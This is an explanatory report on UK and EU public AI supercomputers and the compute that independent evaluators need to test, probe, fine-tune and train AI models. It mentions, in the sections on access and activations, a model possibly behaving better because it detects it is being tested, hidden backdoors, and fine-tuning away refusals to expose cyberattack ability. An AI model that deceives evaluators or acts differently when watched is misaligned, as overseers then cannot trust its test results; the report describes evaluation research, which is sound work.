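# Public AI supercomputers in the UK and EU and the independent examination of AI models

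## Who examines AI models, and why public supercomputers were offered to them

The UK and the European Union (EU) have both spent public money on supercomputers built for artificial intelligence (AI). The British machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn and Zenith in Cambridge, make up the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national service that gives researchers and companies time on them. In the EU, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) co-funds supercomputers with the countries that host them and allocates the EU's share of the machines' time. Most users want these machines for drug discovery, climate modelling or training new AI systems, but some want to use them to examine AI models that private companies have already built.

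Examining a model means testing or studying it to find out what it can do, how it fails and whether it could cause serious harm. An evaluator might ask a model thousands of questions to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, or have it attack a practice computer network to see how well it breaks in. Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into misbehaving. Other researchers study the model's internal workings. Scrutiny is independent if the people doing it do not work for the developer and can publish or report what they find. Independent scrutiny matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

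### What a model is and what it takes to run one

A language model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. Training a frontier model takes far more computing than answering one question, but a thorough examination involves many questions, and some studies require researchers to train their own models.

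Both jobs run on AI processors, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Policy documents also call these chips "accelerators" and use "compute" to mean processing power. Supercomputing centres award time in GPU hours, each equal to one GPU used for one hour. French researchers trained the language model BLOOM on 384 GPUs over four months, according to the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). That comes to roughly 1.1 million GPU hours.

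Hardware is more useful to an outside examiner if the developer has published the model's weights. Anyone with enough GPUs can run, inspect and alter such an open-weight model without the developer's permission or knowledge. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Outsiders send the model questions through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can log what they ask, limit how much they ask and cut them off.

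A public supercomputer does not solve this second problem by itself. Even the owner of the fastest machine in Europe cannot run a closed model without a copy of the weights, and getting one requires either a legal power or the developer's agreement. Researchers can use public hardware to study open-weight models and to run experiments on models they train themselves. If a developer hands over a copy of a closed model, public hardware can also host it on a machine the developer does not own.

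Researchers without such a machine have to rent or borrow one. The 2023 review's expert panel found that some British public-sector researchers were using private companies' systems free of charge. It judged this access "ad hoc, preferential" and unsuitable as a long-term basis for important public research. Researchers can instead rent from a commercial cloud company, but some told the panel they could not afford to. The biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models or hold large stakes in firms that do. An examiner who relies on them for computing may therefore depend on a company with an interest in the result.

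### The examiners

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the most established government evaluator in Europe. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and its work includes evaluating and red-teaming models and analysing the risks of the most advanced ones. The UK government wrote in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) that the institute has to operate "independently, flexibly, and at scale", and that it needs reliable computing in a secure setting to do so.

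UK AISI's nearest EU counterpart is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The act allows the Commission to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office is therefore both a regulator and an evaluator, whereas UK AISI cannot compel developers to do anything.

Outside government, university groups do much of the research on how models work inside and how to test them, and non-profit organisations such as METR, based in California, evaluate frontier models. These groups are not entitled to a share of a state's computing budget. A university team that wants to run a large open-weight model has to get GPU hours through a grant, a donation from a company or a competition for time on a shared machine.

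### How the UK came to build the AIRR

The AIRR began as a science and growth project. In June 2022 the UK government launched a review of the country's computing needs over the following decade, and appointed a panel under Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also a vice president of research at Google. Some respondents raised safety from the start. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked the panel to support research that scrutinises AI systems. Another submission, *Future of compute review*, called for more capacity for academics, especially those working on beneficial applications, safety and security. It argued that whoever has access to large-scale compute will shape the interests and incentives behind AI.

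In March 2023 the panel reported that British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then a standard processor for AI research. It recommended an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-specification processors by that summer. Its reasons were economic growth, scientific standing, the risk of losing talent and the ambition to make Britain an "AI superpower". It based the figure of 3,000 on the existing supply, competitor countries' investment and the needs of British researchers, including training runs larger than BLOOM's. The estimate did not include the computing power needed to examine other people's models.

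The panel wrote one paragraph on risk. It suggested that the government consider ethical and safety oversight of the research done with public compute, and perhaps fund work on ways to monitor how compute is used. Both ideas concern monitoring the people who use large computers, rather than giving independent researchers a computer to monitor developers. GovAI's *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023) objected that the risks had received "only a short paragraph in a long report", with no practical recommendations. It proposed four remedies, one of which was to help academics get access to large pre-trained models.

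In its chapter on infrastructure, the panel proposed that public systems provide a platform on which companies could securely share their private models with selected users, an arrangement called structured access. This may be the review's most useful proposal for independent scrutiny, because it offers a way to bring a closed model onto a public machine. But the panel did not present it as a safety measure, and left it out of the recommendation that created the AIRR.

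Safety became a more prominent reason for building public supercomputers in the UK during 2023. In September, when ministers chose Bristol as the site for Isambard-AI, the UK government's *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation* put innovation and discovery ahead of the "safe use of the technology". Seven weeks later, on the day its AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, the government raised funding for the AIRR's first phase from £100 million to £300 million. The announcement, the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, began with the plan to give the Frontier AI Taskforce and leading researchers supercomputers "to analyse the safety of advanced AI models". The government also promised the Taskforce priority access.

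There are reasons not to read too much into that announcement. A government hosting a safety summit had an incentive to describe its new computers as safety equipment, and a press release does not bind anyone to provide a share of machine time. Even in this one, the stated targets for Dawn were fusion energy, healthcare and climate modelling. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body that leads on the AIRR, repeated the promise to the Taskforce in its own account, *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, but described the AIRR first of all as a facility for public researchers, academia and industry.

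By the time Isambard-AI formally launched, on 17 July 2025, a Labour government had replaced the Conservative one and the emphasis had changed again. The UK government's launch announcement, *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs, economic growth*, promised new medicines, a better health service, lower emissions and less reliance on foreign computing power. It did not mention AI safety or UK AISI. Ministers said priority would go to projects that served national goals, particularly economic growth and the health service.

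The *UK Compute Roadmap*, a policy paper published the same day, did still provide for safety work. The fifth of its ten actions guarantees dedicated capacity for UK AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, a government team that backs British AI companies. This commitment is firmer than anything in the Bletchley announcement, but also narrower. In 2023 the government had offered the machines to the Taskforce and to "leading British researchers" for safety work. In 2025 it set capacity aside for one public institute, and its examples of the scientific missions it wanted academics to pursue on the AIRR were engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A university group studying the safety of AI models could still apply, but without a mission of its own. The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, also leaves safety out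 of the service's aims, which it gives as relieving a shortage of public compute, speeding up innovation and supporting growth.

### How the EU came to build AI factories

The EU took another route because it already had the supercomputers. In its survey of public compute programmes in several countries, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes between states that set up new schemes for AI, as the UK did, and those that adapt their existing scientific computing programmes. EuroHPC, which dates from 2018, belongs to the second group. It works under a regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in July 2021. The regulation set six objectives for EuroHPC, aimed mainly at building up supercomputing for European science and industry.

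On 13 September 2023, the same day the UK government announced Isambard-AI, the European Commission said it would open the EuroHPC supercomputers to European start-ups to train AI models. The existing regulation did not allow EuroHPC to offer the kind of service this required. The Commission published its *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) in January 2024, and the Council adopted the change that June. The final text, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024), gave EuroHPC a seventh objective, to develop and operate "AI factories".

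An AI factory is a supercomputing centre with a data centre, staff who help users, and a machine, or part of one, suited to AI. EuroHPC has since selected 19 of them. The Council's stated aim was a "highly competitive and innovative AI ecosystem", and start-ups come first in the regulation's title and in much of its text. Small companies are to have dedicated access. The EuroHPC JU (2024) has described the intended users more broadly, as start-ups, small and larger companies, universities and the public sector, which could include a public evaluator.

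Safety enters the regulation mostly through the phrase "trustworthy and ethical AI", and its role there differs from its role at Bletchley. The Council presented the AI factories as a complement to the AI Act. The act would set the rules, and the supercomputers would help European firms build products that followed them. Safety is therefore a condition users have to meet. The Council did not describe it as a separate use of the machines, and did not give the AI Office any role involving them, even though the Commission had set up that office on the day it proposed the AI factories.

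The regulation leaves it unclear whether independent evaluators can use the AI factories' machines. Under one provision, the machines are primarily for the "development, testing, evaluation and validation" of large general-purpose models and new applications. The Council probably had in mind developers checking their own work, but the wording would also cover an independent evaluator. Under another provision, only proposals for *developing* trustworthy and ethical models, systems and applications can receive access. On a strict reading, that excludes a team that only wants to test somebody else's model. A more generous reading would treat a testing tool as an application, or the testing itself as part of development. The regulation leaves EuroHPC's governing board to define the access conditions, so the answer depends on how the board and its reviewers apply them.

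Both the UK and the EU now plan to add far more capacity, in the EU's case through much larger sites called AI gigafactories. How much of this helps independent scrutiny depends first on whether evaluators and safety researchers may apply for time at all. It also depends on whether they get priority, either through a reserved share of the machine or by having their jobs run first. Finally, they need enough GPU hours to examine the models they need to study, and they need those hours in time for the work to be useful.

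## What examining a model requires from a computer

Researchers examine AI models in five main ways. They can send questions to a closed model through the developer's interface, or run an open-weight model on their own hardware and question it directly. They can study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They can fine-tune a model, training it a little further on new data, and measure how its behaviour changes. Or they can train several models from scratch that differ in one respect and compare them. These methods differ greatly in what they require from a computer.

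| Kind of work | GPUs and GPU hours | Notice | Network | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model through the developer's interface | None for the model; ordinary processors for the tests | Days, at the developer's choosing | Constant connection to the developer | Often a non-disclosure agreement; the developer can see the questions |
| Running an open-weight model | 16 GPUs for a model of a trillion parameters, or 384 GPU hours a day | Days to weeks after release | One large download, then none | No duty to the developer; test questions and dangerous answers need protection |
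| Studying activations | The same GPUs for weeks or months; thousands of GPU hours | Weeks | One large download, plus fast local storage | As for running the model |
| Fine-tuning | From 2 GPUs for a small model to about 200 for a very large one; far more GPU hours for testing than for training | Weeks | One large download | The altered model may itself be dangerous |
| Training from scratch | Hundreds of GPUs; about 15,000 GPU hours for each mid-sized model | Months | Fast links between GPUs | Low, unless the training data are hazardous |

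### Testing a closed model through the developer's interface

To test a closed model, an evaluator writes a program that sends it prompts over the internet, collects the answers and scores them. The model runs on the developer's GPUs, which do most of the computing. Some tests involve agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a command line. For these, the evaluator must also supply the test computers the agent works on, and isolate them from the internet if the task involves hacking. Ordinary processors are enough for this, so a large GPU machine adds little.

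METR worked this way when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave it access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. METR could use the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. This approval requirement limited the evaluation's independence, and owning more hardware would not have let METR avoid it.

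With "black-box" access, evaluators see only what goes into a model and what comes out. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers or the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets evaluators study and alter all of its internal workings. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that each step makes the results more reliable. With black-box access, an evaluator has to estimate how often a model behaves badly by querying it repeatedly. If the developer also reveals the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, the evaluator can calculate some of those rates directly. Black-box testing has also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

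Evaluators who wait until a model is on sale face further obstacles. The product's safety filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and the developer's usage limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result. Even before release, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have had deeper access than most.

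### How long evaluators get before a release

Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

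Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They can run the tests they already have and catch the obvious problems. Failing to find a dangerous capability in one week is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Testing before release continued in 2026. METR lists its evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. One of them, done in partnership with Anthropic, covers Claude Opus 5.5 and is dated 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. But access more than a few weeks before launch remained rare, as *Frontier AI Auditing* found.

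The French company Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its interface on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, which gave outsiders 17 working days with the preview. Mistral kept training the model during that time, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well an agent writes code, rose from 28% to 41% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone who had measured the preview would have underestimated the released model. Charnock and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of long windows before release, because developers often keep changing a model until the last moment.

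Public weights largely remove this problem, because researchers can keep the exact version they tested and others can repeat the work years later, even if the developer has replaced the model or closed down. The deadline is also less strict, but a warning is still more useful in the first week than in the sixth month, because the public can use an open-weight model from the day of its release and its developer cannot recall it.

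### The weights stay with the developer

Public supercomputers cannot currently host the leading closed models, because the developers normally keep the weights on machines they control. They do this for commercial and security reasons, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying for its training and could strip out its safeguards. Even partial access carries some risk, since outsiders have worked out details of a model's design from the probabilities it returned. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour arrangements in which the weights never leave the developer. Evaluators could get white-box access through a specially built API or work on site at the developer. Either arrangement could greatly improve the evaluation, but the evaluator would still be using the developer's computers.

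Technical tools might eventually let a developer put a model on somebody else's machine without exposing it. One candidate is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read it. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Existing enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

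In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its closed reasoning models on Venado, a US government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that uses the same type of Nvidia chip as Isambard-AI. Scientists at the national laboratories were to use the model in their research rather than examine it. Still, the agreement suggests that moving a closed model onto a machine like Isambard-AI depends mainly on whether the developer is willing and trusts the site, since the hardware is much the same.

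### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If outsiders can host only open-weight models, it matters how closely those models resemble the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026) gave that closed model 58 points, the highest score in late September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. That put the best open-weight model about 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Mistral claims that its Mistral Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on the index but acknowledges that Chinese ones are ahead, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

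However, an overall score is a poor guide to any particular danger. GLM-5.3 scores 40% on Terminal-Bench, close to Mistral Large 4's 41%. But on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair security flaws in real software, GLM-5.3 scores 29% and Mistral Large 4 scores 79%. Mistral supplied the charts for both comparisons, which is one more reason for outsiders to run the tests themselves.

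Open-weight models are worth examining for their own sake, since anyone can download and alter them. Evaluators can also use them to develop methods that they later apply to closed models. But examining open-weight models cannot reveal whether the newest closed model has an ability that no open-weight model has yet. Evaluators worry most about such abilities, which, judging by past models, are likely to appear first in a closed model.

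### Running an open-weight model: a worked example

The first thing to calculate is memory, because a model runs well only if its weights fit into the memory of the GPUs:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, a common format, they take up about 1,050 gigabytes. Each Nvidia GH200 processor in Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to the *System Specifications* published by BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine, so the model needs at least 11 processors to hold its weights.

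Eleven processors would leave only 6 gigabytes free, which is too little because a running model also needs working memory, mainly to keep track of the text it has read and written so far. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens (words and pieces of words) at a time. Isambard-AI groups its processors in fours, so the practical choices are 12 or 16. Twelve would leave about 100 gigabytes free and 16 nearly 490. Software also divides a model more easily among 16. Running one copy around the clock on 16 processors uses 16 × 24 = 384 GPU hours a day, or about 11,500 in a 30-day month.

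Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters at each step. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces calculation but does little to reduce the memory required. The model may use different parameters for the next word, so all of them have to stay in memory.

The estimate of 16 fits with published instructions for a similar model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which also has about a trillion parameters at one byte each. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, lists 16 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs as the smallest recommended setup. The match is partly luck, because an H800 has less memory than a GH200. H800s usually come in servers of eight, so the next size down from 16 would have been a single server, which is far too small.

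Developers can make a model take up much less space by rounding its weights to use fewer bytes, a process called quantisation. The supercomputing centre Discoverer reports in its user guide, *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, that Kimi K2.6, a later version, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and 594 at about half a byte. In the smaller format it runs on a single server with eight H200 GPUs. The formula predicts only 500 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, but the file also holds scaling factors and some numbers in a finer format, so the formula gives a minimum.

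Quantisation can slightly alter a model's behaviour, so an evaluator should test the version people use, which may not be the compressed copy that fits the available machine. The two can be the same if the developer publishes the model in a compressed format, as Moonshot AI did with its larger Kimi K3. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its compressed weights still come to 1,561 gigabytes.

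Kimi K3 also shows how quickly hardware ages. Its official instructions start with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and omit the H100, the type of GPU inside each GH200. Hyperstack, a cloud company, still ran the model on H100s in July 2026. It needed 32 of them, at $64 an hour, and the model was ready to answer questions 11 minutes after the software started. Nvidia's instructions for the H200 also list 32 GPUs as a requirement. At that size, one copy of Kimi K3 would use 768 GPU hours a day, twice as many as Mistral Large 4. Older public machines can still run such models, but each new generation of models is likely to take up more of the machine.

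### How test runs and long tasks multiply the cost

Simple question-and-answer tests need little computing time because one copy of a model can answer many questions at once. For example, an evaluator might put 10,000 questions to Mistral Large 4 and get answers averaging 1,000 tokens. If one copy produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its conversations, the test takes just under three hours and uses about 45 GPU hours.

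Agent tests cost much more, because a single attempt can last for hours. The calculation is:

GPU hours = GPUs per copy × number of runs × hours per run ÷ runs that one copy can handle at once

A test might have 200 tasks. Models do not act the same way every time, so the evaluator tries each task 10 times, which makes 2,000 runs. In this example, one copy of the model on 16 GPUs can handle 20 runs at once.

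| Length of each run | Time needed on one copy | GPU hours | Copies needed to finish within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 days | 800 | 1 (16 GPUs) |
| 2 hours | 8 days | 3,200 | 2 (32 GPUs) |
| 8 hours | 33 days | 12,800 | 5 (80 GPUs) |
| 24 hours | 100 days | 38,400 | 15 (240 GPUs) |

The table assumes 20 runs at once. At 10, every figure for time and GPU hours would double. One copy of the model can serve more agents if they spend much of their time waiting for other programs to finish, and fewer if they build up very long records of their work, which fill the working memory.

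Other choices further multiply the computing required. Mistral Large 4 has three settings for how long it reasons before answering, and testing all of them takes about three times as many runs as testing one. Models also differ in how much they write. On one index of coding tests, Mistral Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3.

Rare behaviour takes especially large amounts of computing to study. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Under the same assumptions as before, 3,000 eight-hour runs take 19,200 GPU hours.

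An evaluator needs enough GPUs at once as well as enough total GPU hours. With 12,800 GPU hours but only 16 GPUs at a time, the eight-hour test in the table would take more than a month. To finish in a week, the evaluator needs 80 GPUs at once. That is a small part of Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 GPUs, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. But on a shared machine, other people may already be using the GPUs the evaluator needs.

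Running an open-weight model puts little load on the network. The evaluator downloads the weights once, which for Mistral Large 4 takes about 15 minutes over a research connection of 10 gigabits a second. The machine can then work offline, and the developer does not see the questions. This helps keep the test secret, which makes it more reliable because developers cannot train their models on its questions. The evaluator still has to protect the questions and any dangerous answers from other users of the machine.

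Licences can impose conditions even when the weights are public. Mistral allows anyone to run and retrain its model, but requires a separate commercial licence to offer it to others as a service. A public centre could save a great deal of memory by running one shared copy for many research groups, but it would have to check whether this requirement applied.

### Studying a model's internal activations

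Activations can give evidence that a model's answers cannot. Apollo Research, for example, raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception in tests might partly reflect the model's ability to detect that it was being tested. The model's answers alone could not settle this. Researchers who can read the activations can look for internal patterns that accompany lying or appear when the model treats a situation as a test. They can also alter those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes.

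One common tool is the probe, a small program that learns to detect a pattern in the activations. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used such methods to identify internal representations of honesty and lying, and other work in which access to activations made red-teaming more effective. They classify full access to activations as white-box access, which outsiders rarely get for closed models.

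Researchers need at least as many GPUs to examine a model as to run it, and they need software that keeps the activations, which programs built for speed discard. The amount of calculation can be modest. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two calculations per active parameter for every token it reads. By that rule, a study of one billion tokens with Mistral Large 4 would take about 10²⁰ calculations. At 400 trillion calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, this would take roughly 70 GPU hours. Research code is often slower, so several hundred GPU hours may be more realistic.

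Storage can be harder to provide. A large model might have 60 layers, each producing 7,000 numbers, called activations, per token. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer take up 14,000 bytes per token, or 14 terabytes for a billion tokens. Keeping all 60 layers would take 840 terabytes. Researchers therefore usually save only a few layers, or analyse the activations as the model produces them and then discard them.

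This work also tends to be exploratory. Researchers try an idea, look at the result and change the experiment, and they need the model to stay loaded throughout. A team that kept 16 GPUs for eight hours a day over 40 working days would use 5,120 GPU hours, even if the processors were idle for much of that time. Supercomputing centres often run jobs from a queue, which suits long calculations better than trial and error. Smaller models are much easier to work with, since one with 7 billion parameters fits on a single GPU.

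### Fine-tuning a model to measure how its behaviour changes

Evaluators fine-tune models partly to find abilities that safety training has hidden. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. If a small amount of extra training removes the refusals, the evaluator can measure that ability and better estimate the worst case. This is particularly relevant to open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them too. Mistral says that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. An outside team could fine-tune the model to find out how little training it takes to lower that rate.

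Training a model takes more memory than running it. In the usual method, the computer stores each parameter along with several other numbers that determine how to adjust it, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, or two GH200s, and one with 70 billion needs 12 GH200s. Mistral Large 4 would need 175 before any allowance for working memory, or about 200 in practice. Researchers can avoid most of this extra memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, which takes only somewhat more memory than running the model. But this lighter method may not show everything that a determined attacker could achieve with full retraining.

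The training is often short. It takes about six calculations per parameter for every token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would use around 30 GPU hours at the speed assumed above. Testing the results takes far more GPU time. A team might compare 10 versions of a model, each trained on different data or for a different length of time, and every version needs the same tests. If the model were as large as Mistral Large 4 and the tests were the two-hour agent runs in the table, the total would be 32,000 GPU hours.

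Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. An evaluator who does this needs no GPUs, but the developer receives the training data and can forbid the kind of data that would reveal a dangerous ability. On a public machine, the evaluator chooses the data but also becomes responsible for the resulting model, which may be capable and lack safeguards. The computing centre has to keep other users from copying the model, and the evaluator needs a rule for when to delete it.

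### Training models from scratch as controlled experiments

Fine-tuning starts from a model that someone else has trained, usually without disclosing exactly what went into it. To learn how a behaviour arises, researchers have to control the training from the beginning. They might train two models identically, except for leaving all text about dangerous biology out of one model's training data, and then test whether the difference in knowledge survives later fine-tuning. Outsiders cannot run this experiment through a developer's interface, even with white-box access, because the training is already over.

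The same rule of six calculations per parameter and token gives the cost. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text:

6 × 7 billion × 500 billion = 2.1 × 10²² calculations

At 400 trillion calculations a second, that takes about 14,600 GPU hours, or two and a half days on 256 GPUs. An experiment with four such models would use around 58,000 GPU hours. BLOOM, which an international collaboration trained on a French supercomputer, took about 1.1 million GPU hours, although on older chips. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes only about 80 GPU hours, so a team can train dozens of them and repeat each experiment to check that the result was not chance.

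Supercomputers suit this work well. The GPUs have to exchange results constantly during training, which requires the fast internal connections that these machines have, and the computer has to save its progress regularly in case a part fails. Researchers need nothing from a developer, and they can plan the experiments months ahead, so a slow application process harms them less than it would a team that wants to test a newly released model.

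The weakness of these experiments is their small scale. A model with 7 billion parameters is less than a hundredth the size of Mistral Large 4, and some abilities and problems appear only in larger models. Researchers can train models of several sizes and check whether an effect grows or shrinks with size. That makes a prediction about frontier models more credible, but testing it still requires access to a frontier model.

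## The machines in service: size, hardware and running conditions

The main public supercomputers in the UK and the EU have about 60,000 GPUs between them. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000, and Isambard-AI, the largest British machine, has 5,448. Each machine in the table has enough GPU memory to hold an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, such as Mistral Large 4. Some suit an evaluator's work better than others, because the sites have different chips, software and rules for running jobs.

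| Machine | GPUs | Memory per GPU | Ordinary processors | Launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 96 GB | Arm | 2024 (first 168 GPUs), 2025 (the rest) |
| Dawn, Cambridge | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 | 128 GB | Intel | 2023 |
| Zenith, Cambridge | AMD MI355X, number undisclosed at launch | 288 GB | AMD | 2026 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 96 GB | Arm | 2025 |
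| LUMI, Kajaani | About 11,900 AMD MI250X | 128 GB | AMD | 2022 |
| Leonardo, Bologna | About 13,800 Nvidia A100 | 64 GB | Intel | 2022 |
| MareNostrum 5, Barcelona | About 4,500 Nvidia H100 | 64 GB | Intel | 2023 |

### The British machines

Each GH200 in Isambard-AI joins an H100 GPU to an ordinary Arm processor. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), a paper on the machine's design, reports that the University of Bristol proposed 3,000 GPUs in July 2023. The government then asked for as large a system as the site's 5 megawatts could support, and the manufacturers fitted in 5,448. The hardware cost more than £200 million. Electricity and staff bring the total to over £300 million for an expected five or six years of service.

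Phase 1 of the machine, with 168 GPUs, began operating in 2024, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the 5,280 GPUs of Phase 2 to be in production by the end of that year. In June 2025, *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025) still described Phase 2 as coming online "imminently". It formally launched in July, about half a year late. If the machine lasts as long as planned, researchers will still be using it in 2030, when its GPU design will be eight years old.

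Cambridge has two systems. Dawn, the older one, uses Intel GPUs and had supported more than 350 projects by January 2026, according to ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK's most powerful supercomputers*. That month, the government announced it would spend £36 million on new AMD GPUs for the site, to be ready in the spring. The resulting machine, Zenith, officially launched in June and opened to its first users in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*.

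Zenith's size is harder to establish because the partners did not disclose its full specifications at the launch, according to ServerNews' *В Кембриджском университете запущен AMD-суперкомпьютер Zenith*. They claim six times Dawn's performance, but the number of GPUs this implies depends on which kind of calculation they compared. If each GPU cost $40,000 to $50,000, including its share of the servers and network, the £36 million budget (about $48 million) would have bought roughly 1,000 to 1,200.

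It is also unclear how long Dawn will remain part of the national service. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* calls Zenith the upgraded version of Dawn, although the two have different chips and separate user guides. The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* lists both as parts of the AIRR, but the UK government's *AI Research Resource* names only Isambard-AI and Zenith. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported that Zenith also serves the National Computational Resource, a programme for British scientists, so not all of its time is for AI.

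Zenith could be very useful to evaluators even with few GPUs, because each GPU has so much memory. One Zenith server has eight GPUs with 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total. The weights of Mistral Large 4 would fit on four of those GPUs, but would need at least 11 on Isambard-AI. The compressed weights of Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that needed 32 H100s, would fit on one Zenith server with more than 700 gigabytes to spare.

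### The EuroHPC machines

JUPITER ranks fifth in the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to the EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The list ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, the high precision that scientific simulations need. JUPITER performed a billion billion of these calculations a second (1 exaFLOP/s) while drawing 15.79 megawatts, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported.

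The other large EuroHPC machines are older or smaller. According to ETN's *LUMI on yhä Pohjolan ylivoimaisesti nopein supertietokone*, LUMI, in Finland, was 11th in the June 2026 TOP500 list at 0.38 exaFLOP/s, using about 7.1 megawatts, and Leonardo, in Italy, reached 0.24 exaFLOP/s. MareNostrum 5, in Spain, has fewer GPUs than either, but they are newer. EuroHPC inaugurated an extension to Leonardo called LISA in June 2026, and LISA first entered the TOP500 in November.

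AI models mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so their users need other figures, but the published ones for Isambard-AI and JUPITER are not directly comparable. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give Isambard-AI's 8-bit speed as over 21 exaFLOP/s, and ap Verlag's *JUPITER* (2026) gives JUPITER's theoretical speed as over 40 exaFLOP/s. The Isambard-AI figure works out at nearly 4 petaFLOP/s (4,000 trillion calculations a second) per GPU, which Nvidia's chips reach only by skipping half the numbers in a calculation, a shortcut many models cannot use. At the same rate, JUPITER's 24,000 GPUs would reach more than 90 exaFLOP/s, so its figure evidently leaves the shortcut out. Since both machines use the GH200, the number of GPUs is a better comparison, and JUPITER has more than four times as many, although its published speed is only about twice as high.

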